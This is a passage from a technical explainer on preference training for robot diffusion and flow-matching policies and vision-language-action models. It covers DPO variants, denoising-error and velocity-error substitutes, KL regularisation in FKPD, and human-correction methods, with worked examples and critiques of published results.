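J = α · log Z(O) − α · KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(A | O) = π_ref(A | O) · exp(r(O, A) / α) / Z(O)

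The normalising constant Z(O) is the total of π_ref · exp(r / α) over all possible chunks, and it makes the probabilities in π\* add up to one. Only the last term of J depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the best policy.

This formula is hard to use directly because computing Z(O) means scoring every possible chunk. Rafailov and colleagues turn it round and solve for the reward:

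r(O, A) = α · log [π\*(A | O) / π_ref(A | O)] + α · log Z(O)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. If the winner A⁺ and the loser A⁻ respond to the same observation, both rewards contain the same α · log Z(O), which cancels. Putting the policy π that is in training in place of π\* gives the loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( α · log [π(A⁺ | O) / π_ref(A⁺ | O)] − α · log [π(A⁻ | O) / π_ref(A⁻ | O)] )

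The earlier example of the forbidden rectangle shows the cancellation. With α = 1 and rewards of 2 for the detour and 0 for the rectangle, the best policy raises the detour's probability from 10 to 45 per cent and lowers the rectangle's from 90 to 55. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 1.51 for the detour and −0.49 for the rectangle. Each is below its reward by log Z = 0.49, so their difference is exactly 2, the difference in reward.

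Rafailov and colleagues prove that this way of writing the reward can represent any reward, up to an added quantity that depends only on the observation and changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy. The gradient has the same form as a reward model's, with log-probabilities in place of scores, and each pair is again weighted by the probability given to the wrong answer. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, a language model could degenerate.

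The reference policy is normally the one that generated the pairs. If that policy is unavailable, as with recordings from another laboratory, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy to imitate the preferred example in each pair.

Both chunks must respond to the same observation, which is easy to arrange with text but harder with robots. Two attempts at stacking blocks may start from the same scene, but after one chunk the arm and the blocks are in different places. Z then differs between the two sides, and the loss treats a lucky situation as a good action. In a simulator, engineers can avoid this by saving the state, drawing two chunks from the policy and playing out each one from that state. Contrastive Preference Learning avoids Z by assuming that people judge by regret, but like DPO it needs log-probabilities.

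### Denoising error as a substitute for probability

DPO needs the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser under both the policy and the reference. For a diffusion policy, each log-probability requires an integral over denoising paths that is impractical to compute.

Ordinary diffusion training involves the same integral, but it minimizes an upper bound instead of computing the integral exactly. Up to a constant, a suitably weighted denoising error is never smaller than the negative log-probability. This bound isn't enough for DPO because, as Shan and colleagues point out, the winner's and loser's log-probabilities enter the loss with opposite signs, so substituting the bound for both doesn't give a bound on the loss.

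Wallace, Dang and colleagues worked around this in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO, a method for image generators. Shan and colleagues follow a similar derivation for robot policies, in four steps.

1. They give a score to each complete denoising path, whose probability is easy to compute, instead of each finished chunk. The reward of a chunk is then the average score of the paths that lead to it.
2. The average should run over the paths by which the policy itself would have reached the chunk, which are hard to sample. The derivation replaces them with noisy versions of the finished chunk, made by adding noise as in ordinary training. This is an approximation. It is reasonable while the policy fits its data well, because denoising then roughly reverses the addition of noise.
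3. The loss now contains an average over noise levels inside the function −log σ. Because that function is convex, moving the average outside can only raise the result, which gives an upper bound. If the argument of σ is 2 at one noise level and −1 at another, the loss of the average is 0.47 and the average loss is 0.72. The bound lets each training step work with a single random noise level.
4. Comparing bell curves of equal width reduces to a squared error in the predicted noise, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level. The method drops these weights, which is a second approximation.

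Let e(A) be the denoising error of the policy on chunk A at the chosen noise level, and e_ref(A) the error of the reference policy on exactly the same noisy chunk. The Diffusion-DPO loss is then

L = −log σ( −κ · { [e(A⁺) − e_ref(A⁺)] − [e(A⁻) − e_ref(A⁻)] } )

The scale κ combines α with the number of denoising steps and other constants. Shan and colleagues print this loss without the logarithm, but their derivation includes it. Their own method drops the reference errors from the comparison and adds an imitation term to keep the policy close to its data.

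Suppose κ is 10 and the reference policy has an error of 0.10 on both chunks. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference, so the argument of σ is zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training then lowers the winner's error to 0.08 and raises the loser's to 0.15. The expression in braces is now −0.02 − 0.05 = −0.07, the argument of σ is 0.7, and the loss is 0.403. The better fit to the winner contributes only 0.2 of that 0.7, and the worse fit to the loser contributes the other 0.5.

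The loss takes little compute because each update needs only four passes through a network, one for each chunk under each policy, no matter how many steps the sampler takes when the robot runs. It also needs no information about how a chunk was produced, so the winner can be a human demonstration and the loser a failed attempt by the robot.

But a low value of this loss doesn't guarantee a low value of the DPO loss it replaces, because the inequality in step 3 holds only for the approximation made in step 2. If preference training moves the policy far from the data it once fitted well, that approximation gets worse as training proceeds, because adding noise no longer matches the policy's own denoising paths as closely.

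### Recording the whole denoising path

The second approach keeps the path the sampler actually took. Yang, Tao and colleagues applied it to image generators in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. Their method, D3PO, treats each denoising step as a decision, as DPPO does for robots.

D3PO gives every step a separate logistic loss. Yang and colleagues rejected the alternative of adding up the log-ratios of all the steps and putting the sum through one logistic function, because storing what the gradient needs for 20 or more steps would take over 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. Using separate losses assumes that if a person prefers one final image, every step towards it was better than the corresponding step towards the other image.

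Separate losses for each step train the network differently from a single loss on their sum. Suppose each of 20 steps has a scaled log-ratio difference of 0.1 in favour of the winner. The sum is 2, so a single logistic loss multiplies the pair's gradient by 0.12. With separate losses, each step's gradient is multiplied by 0.48, close to the 0.5 for a tie. D3PO uses separate losses, so it keeps updating the policy strongly on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

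The derivation also has a gap, because Yang and colleagues omit the normalising constant from their formula for the best policy. This does no harm at the first step, where the two images in a pair start from the same noise and so have the same constant. From the second step on, the partly denoised images differ, so their constants may differ too.

D3PO still worked well on images. When a program labelled the pairs by file size or an aesthetics model's output, the results nearly matched those of methods that received the underlying scores. In another experiment, 16 people compared pairs of images for how well they matched a written prompt. Other raters then judged images for 300 prompts and chose D3PO's 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent for the next best method. However, these experiments involved single images, and a robot has to act again after each chunk.

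### One decision process for denoising and movement

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) extends the idea to robots with a "unified decision process". Unlike in DPPO, the state combines the robot's situation with the starting noise Aᴷ, and a single decision consists of all the chunks that follow, from Aᴷ⁻¹ to the finished A⁰.

The probability of a decision is the product of its bell curves, so its log-ratio is a sum:

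log [π(path) / π_ref(path)] = Σₖ ( ‖Aᵏ⁻¹ − μ_ref‖² − ‖Aᵏ⁻¹ − μ‖² ) / (2σₖ²)

Here μ and μ_ref are the next chunks that the policy and the reference predict from Aᵏ, and σₖ is the spread of the noise that the sampler adds at that step. For example, if a single number has a recorded value of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1, and the reference predicts 0.3 while the new policy predicts 0.4, this step contributes (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.02 = 1.5. The recorded value is then about 4.5 times as probable under the new policy as under the reference. The loss subtracts the loser's sum from the winner's, multiplies the difference by α and applies −log σ.

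The robot has to save the observation, the starting noise and every intermediate chunk for each decision, and the engineers have to know the sampler's noise schedule. With 16 actions of 7 numbers and 20 denoising steps, one path has 2,352 numbers, so an episode of 50 decisions takes less than half a megabyte of storage, excluding camera images. The sampler also has to add noise at every step in the sum. If the spread is zero, the bell curve shrinks to a point and the ratio has no finite value, so some fast samplers can't be used.

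Computation is a bigger burden than storage. A pair of chunks with 20 denoising steps needs 80 network passes per update, while the denoising-error loss needs four. The reference's predictions on a recorded path never change, so storing them halves the number of passes. The memory problem that Yang and colleagues describe can be avoided. The gradient of the summed loss is a single weight times the sum of the steps' gradients, so a program can calculate the weight first, then process the steps one at a time. Vatsa and colleagues used between 4 and 20 denoising steps, which is realistic for a robot.

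Human demonstrations don't fit this scheme because a person who moves the arm by remote control produces only a finished movement, with no starting noise or intermediate chunks. These are also missing from movements planned by another program and from older robot recordings that saved only the executed actions. Engineers could make up a path by adding noise to the finished chunk, but the result would no longer be exact, because this is the approximation in step 2 of the denoising-error loss.

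### What is exact about the exact method

Vatsa and colleagues write that the approximations behind the denoising-error loss "inevitably introduce estimation bias", and that their own method does not need them. This is true of the log-ratio of a recorded path, but their full training loss depends on other assumptions.

One of them concerns the normalising constant, which in the unified process depends on the starting noise as well as the observation, so it cancels only if the two decisions share both. The robot normally draws new noise for every decision, so engineers would have to reuse the noise deliberately. All the variation between the two chunks would then have to come from the remaining denoising steps.

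In practice people compare whole attempts, which creates a larger gap. RoDiF pairs the decisions in the two attempts by order and assumes that each decision in the preferred attempt is probably better than its counterpart. Suppose that in one attempt the robot knocks the green block in its second chunk but recovers and finishes the stack, while in the other it moves cleanly at first but drops the red block at the end. The annotator prefers the finished stack, so the loss makes the knock more probable. After the first chunk, the paired decisions also come from different situations, so their constants differ.

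A path ratio can also differ from the ratio in the original DPO loss, which is for the finished chunk. The ratio for a chunk is the average of the ratios of all the reference paths that lead to it. Suppose two equally likely paths lead to a chunk, and the new policy makes one of them four times as probable and leaves the other unchanged. The chunk is then 2.5 times as probable, which has a logarithm of 0.92. The logarithms of the path ratios are 1.39 and 0, with an average of 0.69, so recorded paths understate the change on average. This discrepancy can persist during training, but at the ideal solution it disappears for a given starting noise, because the reward depends only on the finished chunk and every path to it has the same ratio.

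### Velocity error in flow matching

A flow-matching policy adds no noise as it generates an action, so there are no bell curves to multiply. One could add noise to each integration step and record the resulting path, but this changes the sampler. The simpler option is to replace the denoising error with ℓ(a), the velocity error that the policy already uses in training:

L = −log σ( −κ · { [ℓ(a⁺) − ℓ_ref(a⁺)] − [ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ_ref(a⁻)] } )

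The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example. FPO, the reinforcement-learning method for π0 described earlier, uses the same substitution to convert a decrease in velocity error into a probability ratio.

Han, Sun and Lin (2026), in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?*, work out when this is legitimate. For the straight paths from noise to action used in flow matching, they prove that

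−log π(a | o) = constant + weighted velocity error + interior residual + boundary residual

The interior residual exists because the probability of an action a depends on the product of two gaps at every point along the path. The first is between the model's velocity and the velocity of the straight line to a. The second is between two gradients of log-density, one for the noisy versions of a alone and one for all the samples in the model's flow. The velocity error instead squares the first gap and omits the second. The boundary residual exists because the calculation has to stop just before the finished action, and it vanishes as the stopping point approaches the end.

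The interior residual disappears if the network has learned the best possible velocity for a fixed set of data, because the second gap is then exactly u / (1 − u) times the first. Weighting the velocity error by u / (1 − u) then gives the negative log-probability, apart from the constant and the boundary residual. The weight is 1 halfway along the path and 9 at u = 0.9, so errors near the finished action count far more than in ordinary training, which weights all flow times equally.

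Han and colleagues checked this on artificial distributions with known probabilities. For points with 32 coordinates, the average error in the estimated log-probability was 19.4 with ordinary weighting and 3.0 with the corrected weighting. An error of 3 still means the probability is off by a factor of about 20. A π0 action chunk has 900 coordinates, far more than the 32 in this test.

### How the substitution can mislead

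Preference training compares two networks, and the one being trained is no longer the best fit to any fixed dataset. The difference between their velocity errors equals the log-ratio only if their residuals cancel, and the loss doesn't make them cancel.

Han and colleagues construct a case in which the substitution fails. Each action consists of two numbers, and the demonstrated actions form a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on zero. They add a rotation to the ideal flow for this cloud, so that samples swirl round the centre on their way from noise to action. A round cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the distribution of finished actions doesn't change and every true log-ratio is zero. The velocity errors still rise, because the network now predicts a sideways motion that the straight training lines don't have.

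The same construction can lower the preference loss while leaving the policy's distribution of actions exactly the same. In this example, the winner is at the centre, the loser is one unit away, and the added rotation turns samples by half a radian over the whole path. With ordinary weighting, the rotation raises the winner's average velocity error by 0.17 and the loser's by 0.25, because the added velocity is larger further from the centre. With κ = 10, the loss on these average errors falls from 0.693 to 0.361, a larger drop than in the earlier example.

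Real networks may seldom find such empty solutions, and a wrong ratio doesn't always prevent learning. Han and colleagues trained flow models with a reinforcement-learning version of the substitution, using program-computed rewards. The models reached average rewards of 0.995 on a one-dimensional problem and 0.98 on a two-dimensional one, although their log-ratios were wrong by an average of 7.9 and 1.6. In 32 dimensions the reward was 0.91 and the measured error was over 1,000, though numerical estimates of the residuals also broke down at that size. These figures suggest that the velocity error often points training in a useful direction but is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved.

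Two other results from these tests bear on DPO. The corrected weighting, which helped so much with fixed data, lowered the reward in 32 dimensions from 0.91 to 0.21. Evidently, a weighting that estimates probability better in the ideal case doesn't necessarily make a better training loss. The choice of reference also mattered. The policy and the reference are identical at the start of training, so the estimated and true log-ratios are both zero, and errors can build up only as the two diverge. In tests of different rules for updating the reference, no run with a permanently fixed reference reached a reward of 0.90, while many runs with a regularly updated one did.

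This result is a reason for caution about standard DPO, which keeps its reference fixed. The evidence is indirect, because the tests used a different loss, without comparisons or robots. D3PO's experiments with human labels, however, replaced the reference with the newly trained model after every round.

### Weighing bias against cost

Han and colleagues' analysis supports the claim of bias in principle, at least for flow matching. Their proofs don't cover the denoising error of a diffusion policy, but similar reasoning applies. A suitably weighted denoising error gives a bound on a log-probability, but the difference between two such bounds is neither a bound on the log of the probability ratio nor its true value.

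Vatsa and colleagues did not test whether the bias harms a robot's behaviour. They compared RoDiF with a plain DPO loss on the same recorded paths and with three other preference losses, but not with any method based on denoising error. That comparison would be easy to run, because a denoising-error loss needs only the finished chunks, which every recorded path contains, so both losses could train on identical attempts with identical labels. Shan and colleagues' method, which uses denoising error, matched or beat several established preference methods on most of their simulated tasks with scripted labels, so the bias evidently does not prevent good results.

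Recording the denoising paths adds little overhead and removes one source of error for a diffusion policy that uses few denoising steps and learns only from its own attempts. It makes most sense when people compare two chunks drawn for the same observation, because the remaining assumptions are least demanding in that case. When people compare whole attempts, the assumption that every decision in the preferred attempt was the better one could easily do more damage than the bias that recording the paths removes.

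In many other cases the data or the policy determines which loss engineers can use. If a person takes the controls and corrects the arm, the correction has no denoising path, and a flow-matching policy such as π0 doesn't draw its steps from bell curves unless engineers change its sampler. In both cases the loss has to use denoising or velocity error, and it can fall without the robot's behaviour improving. Engineers therefore need to run the policy during training and measure its success, rather than relying on the loss alone to decide when to stop.

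## Keeping the policy close to its training data

A preference loss can fall while the policy gets worse at reproducing both movements in a pair, including the preferred one. Suppose κ = 10 in the denoising-error loss from the previous section, and the reference policy has an error of 0.10 on both chunks. If training raises the winner's error to 0.20 and the loser's to 0.40, the argument of σ becomes −10 × (0.10 − 0.30) = 2, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127. That is lower than the 0.403 in the earlier example, where the winner's error fell to 0.08. The loss also doesn't measure what the robot now does in place of the two chunks.

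The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors. A squared error can't fall below zero, so improving the winner can widen the gap by at most 0.10, which would bring the loss down to 0.313. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from making the loser less likely, and the loser's error can grow without limit. One network generates both chunks, which often look alike, so making the loser less likely easily makes the winner less likely too.

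### When winner and loser both become less likely

Language models trained on comparisons have the same problem. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for preferred answers becoming less probable while the preference loss falls steadily. This is harmless if the probability moves to other good answers, but it can also move to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning. That happened even when models were trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred and rejected answers both became much less likely after DPO, on test data as well as training data.

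A policy can make all the recorded actions less probable without increasing its loss, by shifting probability to unrecorded actions. Hejna and colleagues give an example in which a robot has three possible actions and the comparisons cover only the first two, each of which wins half the time. A policy that gives the three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a loss of 0.693 per comparison. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has the same loss, although it mostly takes the action nobody compared. Including a reference policy in the loss doesn't prevent this, because both log-ratios fall by the same amount and the loss depends only on the difference between them.

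Their own method, CPL, therefore gives the loser less weight than the winner:

L = −log σ( α · Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) − λ · α · Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) ), with λ between 0 and 1

With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the first policy in the example has a loss of 0.88 and the second 1.43, so minimizing the loss favors the policy that stays with recorded actions. The correction needs log-probabilities, which a diffusion policy can't provide. Denoising errors could replace them, but Shan and colleagues took the more direct approach of penalizing the KL divergence between the policy and its reference.

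### Two directions of KL divergence

FDPP and the derivation of DPO both use the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), as the penalty, which averages over the new policy's actions. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's actions.

Suppose a robot following the reference policy stacks the blocks neatly in seven out of ten attempts and crookedly in nearly all the rest. Once in a million attempts, it leaves the blocks and parks in a corner.

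| New policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Crooked stacks fall from 30% to 1% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Parks in the corner in 10% of attempts, otherwise behaves as before | 1.06 | 0.11 |

Reverse KL heavily penalises behaviour that the reference policy almost never showed, but it allows the new policy to drop some of the old behaviour. Researchers call it mode-seeking because the new policy can settle on one of the reference's modes. Forward KL is mass-covering, which means it penalises the new policy for dropping any of the reference's behaviour, including crooked stacks. It penalises new behaviour only lightly as long as the old behaviour remains likely.

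Shan and colleagues argue that forward KL protects diffusion policies against strange movements better than reverse KL does, although one would expect the opposite from the table.

### Comparisons plus continued imitation

Their method is called FKPD (Forward KL regularized Preference optimization for aligning Diffusion policies), and Shan and colleagues published it at the AAAI conference in 2025. It first trains a diffusion policy by behaviour cloning on all the recordings, good and bad, without using any labels. That policy is the starting point for a second stage, which should raise the score r of the segments the policy generates while keeping the forward KL small:

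J = E[r(ξ)] − w · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Here w is the weight of the penalty, which splits into two parts:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = E_ref[log π_ref(ξ)] − E_ref[log π(ξ)]

The first part of the forward KL doesn't depend on the new policy, so training can ignore it. The second part is an average over the reference policy's behaviour. Since that policy learned to imitate the recordings, Shan and colleagues average over the recordings instead. This leaves the ordinary imitation objective, which the denoising error bounds from above. Penalising forward KL therefore amounts to continuing behaviour cloning during preference training.

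The complete loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( −κ · { e(ξ⁺) − e(ξ⁻) + w · ē − b } )

where e is the denoising error on a segment, ē is its average over all the recordings, and b is a constant. As with Diffusion-DPO, the paper prints the loss without the logarithm, although the explanation that follows includes it. Each segment is a sequence of 64 states and actions, and the policy generates one action per state rather than a chunk.

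The extra term removes the incentive to forget in the opening example. Suppose the pair is typical of the recordings, so that ē is the mean of the two errors, with κ still 10 and b still 0. With w = 1, the loss is 1.31 both before and after the errors rise to 0.20 and 0.40. With w = 2, it rises from 2.13 to 4.02. But at w = 1, forgetting the winner still lowers the loss if the loser's error rises more than three times as much as the winner's.

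### Where the derivation has gaps

To turn the objective J into a loss on comparisons, one has to express the reward through the best policy. Shan and colleagues do this for a different problem, which rewards randomness and has no KL penalty:

maximise E[r(ξ) − α · log π(ξ)], with the solution π\*(ξ) = exp(r(ξ) / α) / Z

They derive the preference loss from this solution and add the forward KL penalty afterwards. Solving the original problem directly gives

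π\*(ξ) = w · π_ref(ξ) / (c − r(ξ))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward is then c − w · π_ref / π\*, which contains a plain ratio of probabilities instead of a logarithm, and would lead to a different preference loss. FKPD's loss is a reasonable combination of two aims, but minimising it doesn't solve the problem that the derivation starts from.

The constant Z doesn't cancel either, because the winner and loser usually pass through different states. CPL derives almost the same preference loss without this gap in the argument by assuming that annotators judge by regret. The labels in FKPD's main experiments came from estimates of regret, so CPL's derivation justifies FKPD's preference term better than FKPD's own does.

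The last step moves the imitation term from outside the logistic function to inside it. Shan and colleagues say they do this only to make w easier to choose, and that the term stays close enough to zero not to disturb the Bradley-Terry model. Their settings suggest otherwise. Shan and colleagues used κ = 500 and b = 0 on every task, with w = 1 on most manipulation tasks. Their plots for a drawer-opening task show denoising errors of about 0.2 or more. The imitation term then lowers the argument of the logistic function by about 100 or more, and −log σ(−x) is practically equal to x when x is that large. The loss becomes a straight line:

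L ≈ κ · { e(ξ⁺) − e(ξ⁻) + w · ē }

With a linear loss, every preference pair influences the policy equally, whether or not the policy already ranks it correctly. This removes the pair weighting that helps keep standard DPO stable, though FKPD's imitation term may compensate.

The straight line also makes it easier to see what the method trains. The labelled segments are a random sample of the recordings, so ē is on average the mean of the winners' and losers' errors, and the expression in braces averages

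(1 + w/2) · e(ξ⁺) − (1 − w/2) · e(ξ⁻)

With w = 1, this is 1.5 times the winner's error minus half the loser's, so training pushes the policy away from losers a third as strongly as it pulls it towards winners. With w = 2, the value used for all the walking and running tasks, the loser's term is zero and the policy only imitates the winners. This conclusion holds only if the code matches the printed formula and settings, with the logarithm restored.

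### Scores in simulation

Shan and colleagues tested FKPD only in simulation. They trained a separate policy for each task and gave it the simulator's state instead of camera images. The first six tasks came from MetaWorld, a collection of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. For these tasks, they reused the recordings from CPL's tests, which contain 2,500 episodes per task from a policy that succeeded about half the time. As in those tests, a program labelled the pairs using estimates of regret.

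The "sparse" set has 10,000 labels, from 20,000 segments that were each used in one comparison. The "dense" set has about 3.1 million labels, because the program compared every pair among 2,500 segments. The table gives success rates in per cent for the sparse set. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest baseline, trains the policy to imitate all the segments and then only those that won their comparison.

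| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | FKPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 67.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| Button Press | 21.4 | 19.5 | 29.8 | 33.3 |
| Door Open | 63.6 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 84.3 |
| Drawer Open | 63.5 | 76.2 | 79.1 | 91.3 |
| Plate Slide | 41.9 | 55.5 | 56.4 | 66.3 |
| Sweep Into | 50.9 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 76.3 |

FKPD did best on four of the six tasks, and CPL on the other two. FKPD's average success rate was 71 per cent, and CPL's was 68 per cent. On the dense set, FKPD again did best on four tasks, while CPL did better on Bin Picking (80.0 against 77.0) and Plate Slide (61.1 against 58.3).

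Shan and colleagues attribute FKPD's advantage over CPL to its diffusion policy, which can represent more complicated behaviour than CPL's bell-curve policy. That may be right, but the two methods also differ in their losses and in how they keep the policy near its training data. Training a bell-curve policy with FKPD's loss would help separate these causes.

The margins also depend on tuning. On Door Open, changing w from 1 to 0.75 or 1.25 lowered success from 84.3 to about 77 per cent, slightly below both CPL and P-IQL. Setting b to −0.25 gave 80.0 per cent. If the loss is a straight line in this range, this change to b only adds a constant to the loss and does not affect training, so the four-point difference would be due to chance. Each score is an average over only three training runs.

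The other six datasets are D4RL recordings of simulated walking, hopping and running robots, where 100 is again roughly expert level.

| Dataset | P-IQL | CPL | FKPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, expert | 109.8 | 107.9 | 107.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 84.5 | 64.5 | 80.5 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 83.6 | 90.9 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d, replay | 71.2 | 48.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper, replay | 68.9 | 111.2 | 100.7 |
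| HalfCheetah, replay | 42.3 | 45.3 | 45.5 |

Shan and colleagues write that FKPD outperforms CPL on five of these datasets, but in their averages it scores higher on four, and on one of those by 0.2 points. P-IQL has the highest score on three datasets and FKPD on two.

In this comparison, FKPD also used a critic, learned from the same preference data, to filter out poor actions before the robot executed them. CPL had no such filter, so FKPD's scores reflect the combined effect of its loss and the critic. If the loss with w = 2 does little more than imitate winners, then most of FKPD's lead over supervised fine-tuning, such as 69.3 against 33.9 on Walker2d replay, must come from something else, perhaps the critic or the diffusion policy.

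Some of the competitors' scores seem to come from experiments with different labels. CPL's score on Walker2d replay, 48.3 ± 3.7, is identical to the one Hejna and colleagues got from 500 human comparisons. Three of the P-IQL scores match results in *Preference Transformer* (2023), for which the researchers themselves compared 100 or 500 pairs per dataset. FKPD learned from dense scripted labels, so its 21-point lead over CPL on Walker2d replay may come more from the labels than from the method. The matching hopper scores are also in swapped rows, which suggests that the table's rows were mislabelled. If the competitors' hopper scores are swapped back, FKPD still beats CPL on four datasets.

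Another comparison, in the paper's appendix, has a similar problem. FKPD scored lower than CPL on two datasets in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen (53.1 against 76.3 and 56.5 against 75.1), and higher on two kitchen datasets (56.0 against 52.5 and 63.5 against 49.4). Shan and colleagues took the other methods' scores from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which used human labels. That paper first appeared nine months before CPL, so the column headed "CPL" may contain another method's results.

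### What the regularisation test isolates

The most useful experiment compares safeguards on the same diffusion policy. Shan and colleagues trained the policy with FKPD's loss, with the Diffusion-DPO loss (which they call reverse KL), and with a preference loss that had no safeguard. They measured how much the success rate or return changed from its level before preference training. All the labels were scripted.

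| Task | Forward KL (FKPD) | Reverse KL (Diffusion-DPO) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Drawer Open | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Button Press | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Walker2d, replay | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper, replay | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| HalfCheetah, replay | +15% | −45% | −101% |

These are relative changes. If the Drawer Open runs match those in the main table, the policy started at about 62 per cent success and ended at 91 per cent with FKPD, 66 with Diffusion-DPO and 16 without either. On the D4RL tasks, the policy without a safeguard lost almost all of its earlier return, while the one trained with Diffusion-DPO lost between 34 and 89 per cent.

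Shan and colleagues also tracked denoising errors on Drawer Open and Walker2d replay. Without a safeguard, the policy ranked more pairs correctly as training went on, but its errors on both winners and losers also rose, as in the opening example. Diffusion-DPO had the same problem, but less severely, while FKPD kept both errors near their original level. This is good evidence that the failure occurs in practice and that the share of correctly ranked pairs is a poor measure of policy quality.

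The evidence that the direction of the KL divergence explains the results is much weaker. Diffusion-DPO's derivation starts from a reverse KL penalty, but its final loss doesn't use actions generated by the new policy. The reference errors in the loss are fixed numbers that, as Shan and colleagues point out, act like an offset inside the logistic function. They affect how strongly each pair pulls on the policy, but they don't stop the new policy's errors on both members of the pair from rising. Training therefore never computes the reverse KL penalty that appeared to weigh so heavily against parking in the corner, so this experiment doesn't contradict the table of KL values.

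FKPD includes an explicit imitation loss, and the experiment shows that adding one helps. To test whether the direction of the KL penalty matters, one could compare FKPD with a method that uses an explicit reverse KL penalty. To compute that penalty, one could sample actions from the new policy in recorded states and compare each denoising step with the reference policy's prediction, as FDPP does. This requires extra computation but no new robot attempts. A second test could add the imitation loss to Diffusion-DPO and keep the reference errors. If that worked as well as FKPD, the imitation loss would be the likely cause of the improvement.

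Shan and colleagues also tested the methods on points in a plane instead of robot actions. The training points form several clusters, and a program labels points further up and to the right as preferred. After training with Diffusion-DPO, many samples scored well but lay outside every cluster, whereas FKPD's samples mostly stayed inside the clusters and still scored fairly well. A robot might have no safe way to carry out an action that far from its data. But this test compares the same two losses, so it has the same limitation.

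Continued imitation also has a drawback, because FKPD imitates every recording and about half of the attempts in the MetaWorld data failed. A large w therefore preserves bad behaviour along with useful skills, just as forward KL penalises removing crooked stacks. An engineer could imitate only the winners, or only trusted demonstrations, and use the other recordings only in comparisons. FlowPRO, a method for flow-matching VLAs, uses a proximal regulariser to limit how far preference training moves the policy.

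## Preference training of vision-language-action models from human corrections

FlowPRO takes its preference pairs from human corrections. An operator watches the robot, takes over when a movement is about to go wrong, and steers the arm by hand. In each pair, the operator's movement is the winner and the robot movement it replaced is the loser.

A correction shows what a good movement looks like, whereas an annotator comparing two clips may have only poor ones to choose from. Engineers can therefore discard the robot's original action and train the policy to imitate the correction. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, takes this approach. The current policy runs, an expert supplies the right actions for the situations it reaches, and the policy trains again on the enlarged set of demonstrations. DAgger already uses everything except the robot's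 original action, so preference training on corrections is worthwhile only if it does better than DAgger.

A correction is weaker evidence of what someone prefers than a comparison, though, because the operator never compares two finished behaviours. They stop the robot when they predict it will fail, so a nervous operator can cause a movement that would have worked to be treated as the worse one. The operator's own movement is assumed to be better, even if it was clumsy. Operators also have to be able to do the task through the robot's controls, whereas the researchers who taught a simulated hopper to do backflips only had to recognise a good backflip.

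### Whole attempts, ranked by a program

Earlier preference training for VLAs did without corrections. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied DPO to complete attempts by OpenVLA, which outputs actions as tokens and so provides the probabilities that DPO needs. The log-ratio of an attempt is the sum over its steps:

log [π(ξ) / π_ref(ξ)] = Σ log [π(aₜ | oₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | oₜ)]

The sums for the winning and losing attempts then go into the DPO loss. Both attempts start from the same scene, so the normalising constant cancels, at least if actions have predictable results.

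No person chose the winners. A vision-language model divided each task into stages, another vision model marked key points in the images, and a language model wrote a cost function for every stage. A program then scored each attempt as

λ₁ · log π(ξ) + λ₂ · exp(−total cost) + λ₃ · success

where success is 1 or 0 and the λs are weights. The log π(ξ) term favours whatever the policy already tends to do, which has no clear connection with anyone's preferences. The program paired each of the best attempts at a task with each of the worst, and after training it repeated the process with the new policy.

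Across 300 trials on 30 real tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 32.3 per cent for imitation and 39.3 per cent for DPO applied to single steps. When the cost functions emphasized safety, the real robot's collision rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent. Ranking by the full score also worked better than using success alone. In simulation, it led to a success rate of 43.1 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent for randomly chosen pairs of successes and failures.

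The trajectory-level loss gives every action in an attempt the same credit or blame. If a robot makes no mistakes for nine seconds and drops the block in the tenth, the loss lowers the probability of all ten seconds of movement.

### Good and bad moments

A correction shows roughly when things went wrong. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this timing to label single actions. Its method, HAPO, marks the ten steps before each takeover as bad and all others, including the operator's, as good. It doesn't pair the failing action with its replacement because the two seldom respond to the same observation. By the time the operator takes over, the robot may already have pushed a part aside.

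With r as the log-ratio of an action under the policy and the reference, and z as the KL divergence between the two, the loss for an action is

−λ_good · σ(r − z) if it is good, and −λ_bad · σ(z − r) if it is bad

This form comes from KTO, a method that trains language models on unpaired labels, and HAPO adds the weights. Neighbouring tokens can stand for almost the same movement, but a token's probability doesn't reflect that, so HAPO also measures the distance between the policy's movement and the recorded one. A large distance raises λ_good and lowers λ_bad, so training concentrates on good movements that the policy can't yet reproduce and bad ones that it still makes.

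Xia and colleagues tested HAPO with OpenVLA on four simulated tasks, using human corrections from 50 attempts per task.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% |
| DAgger | 39.0% |
| DPO, with losers made by adding noise | 37.0% |
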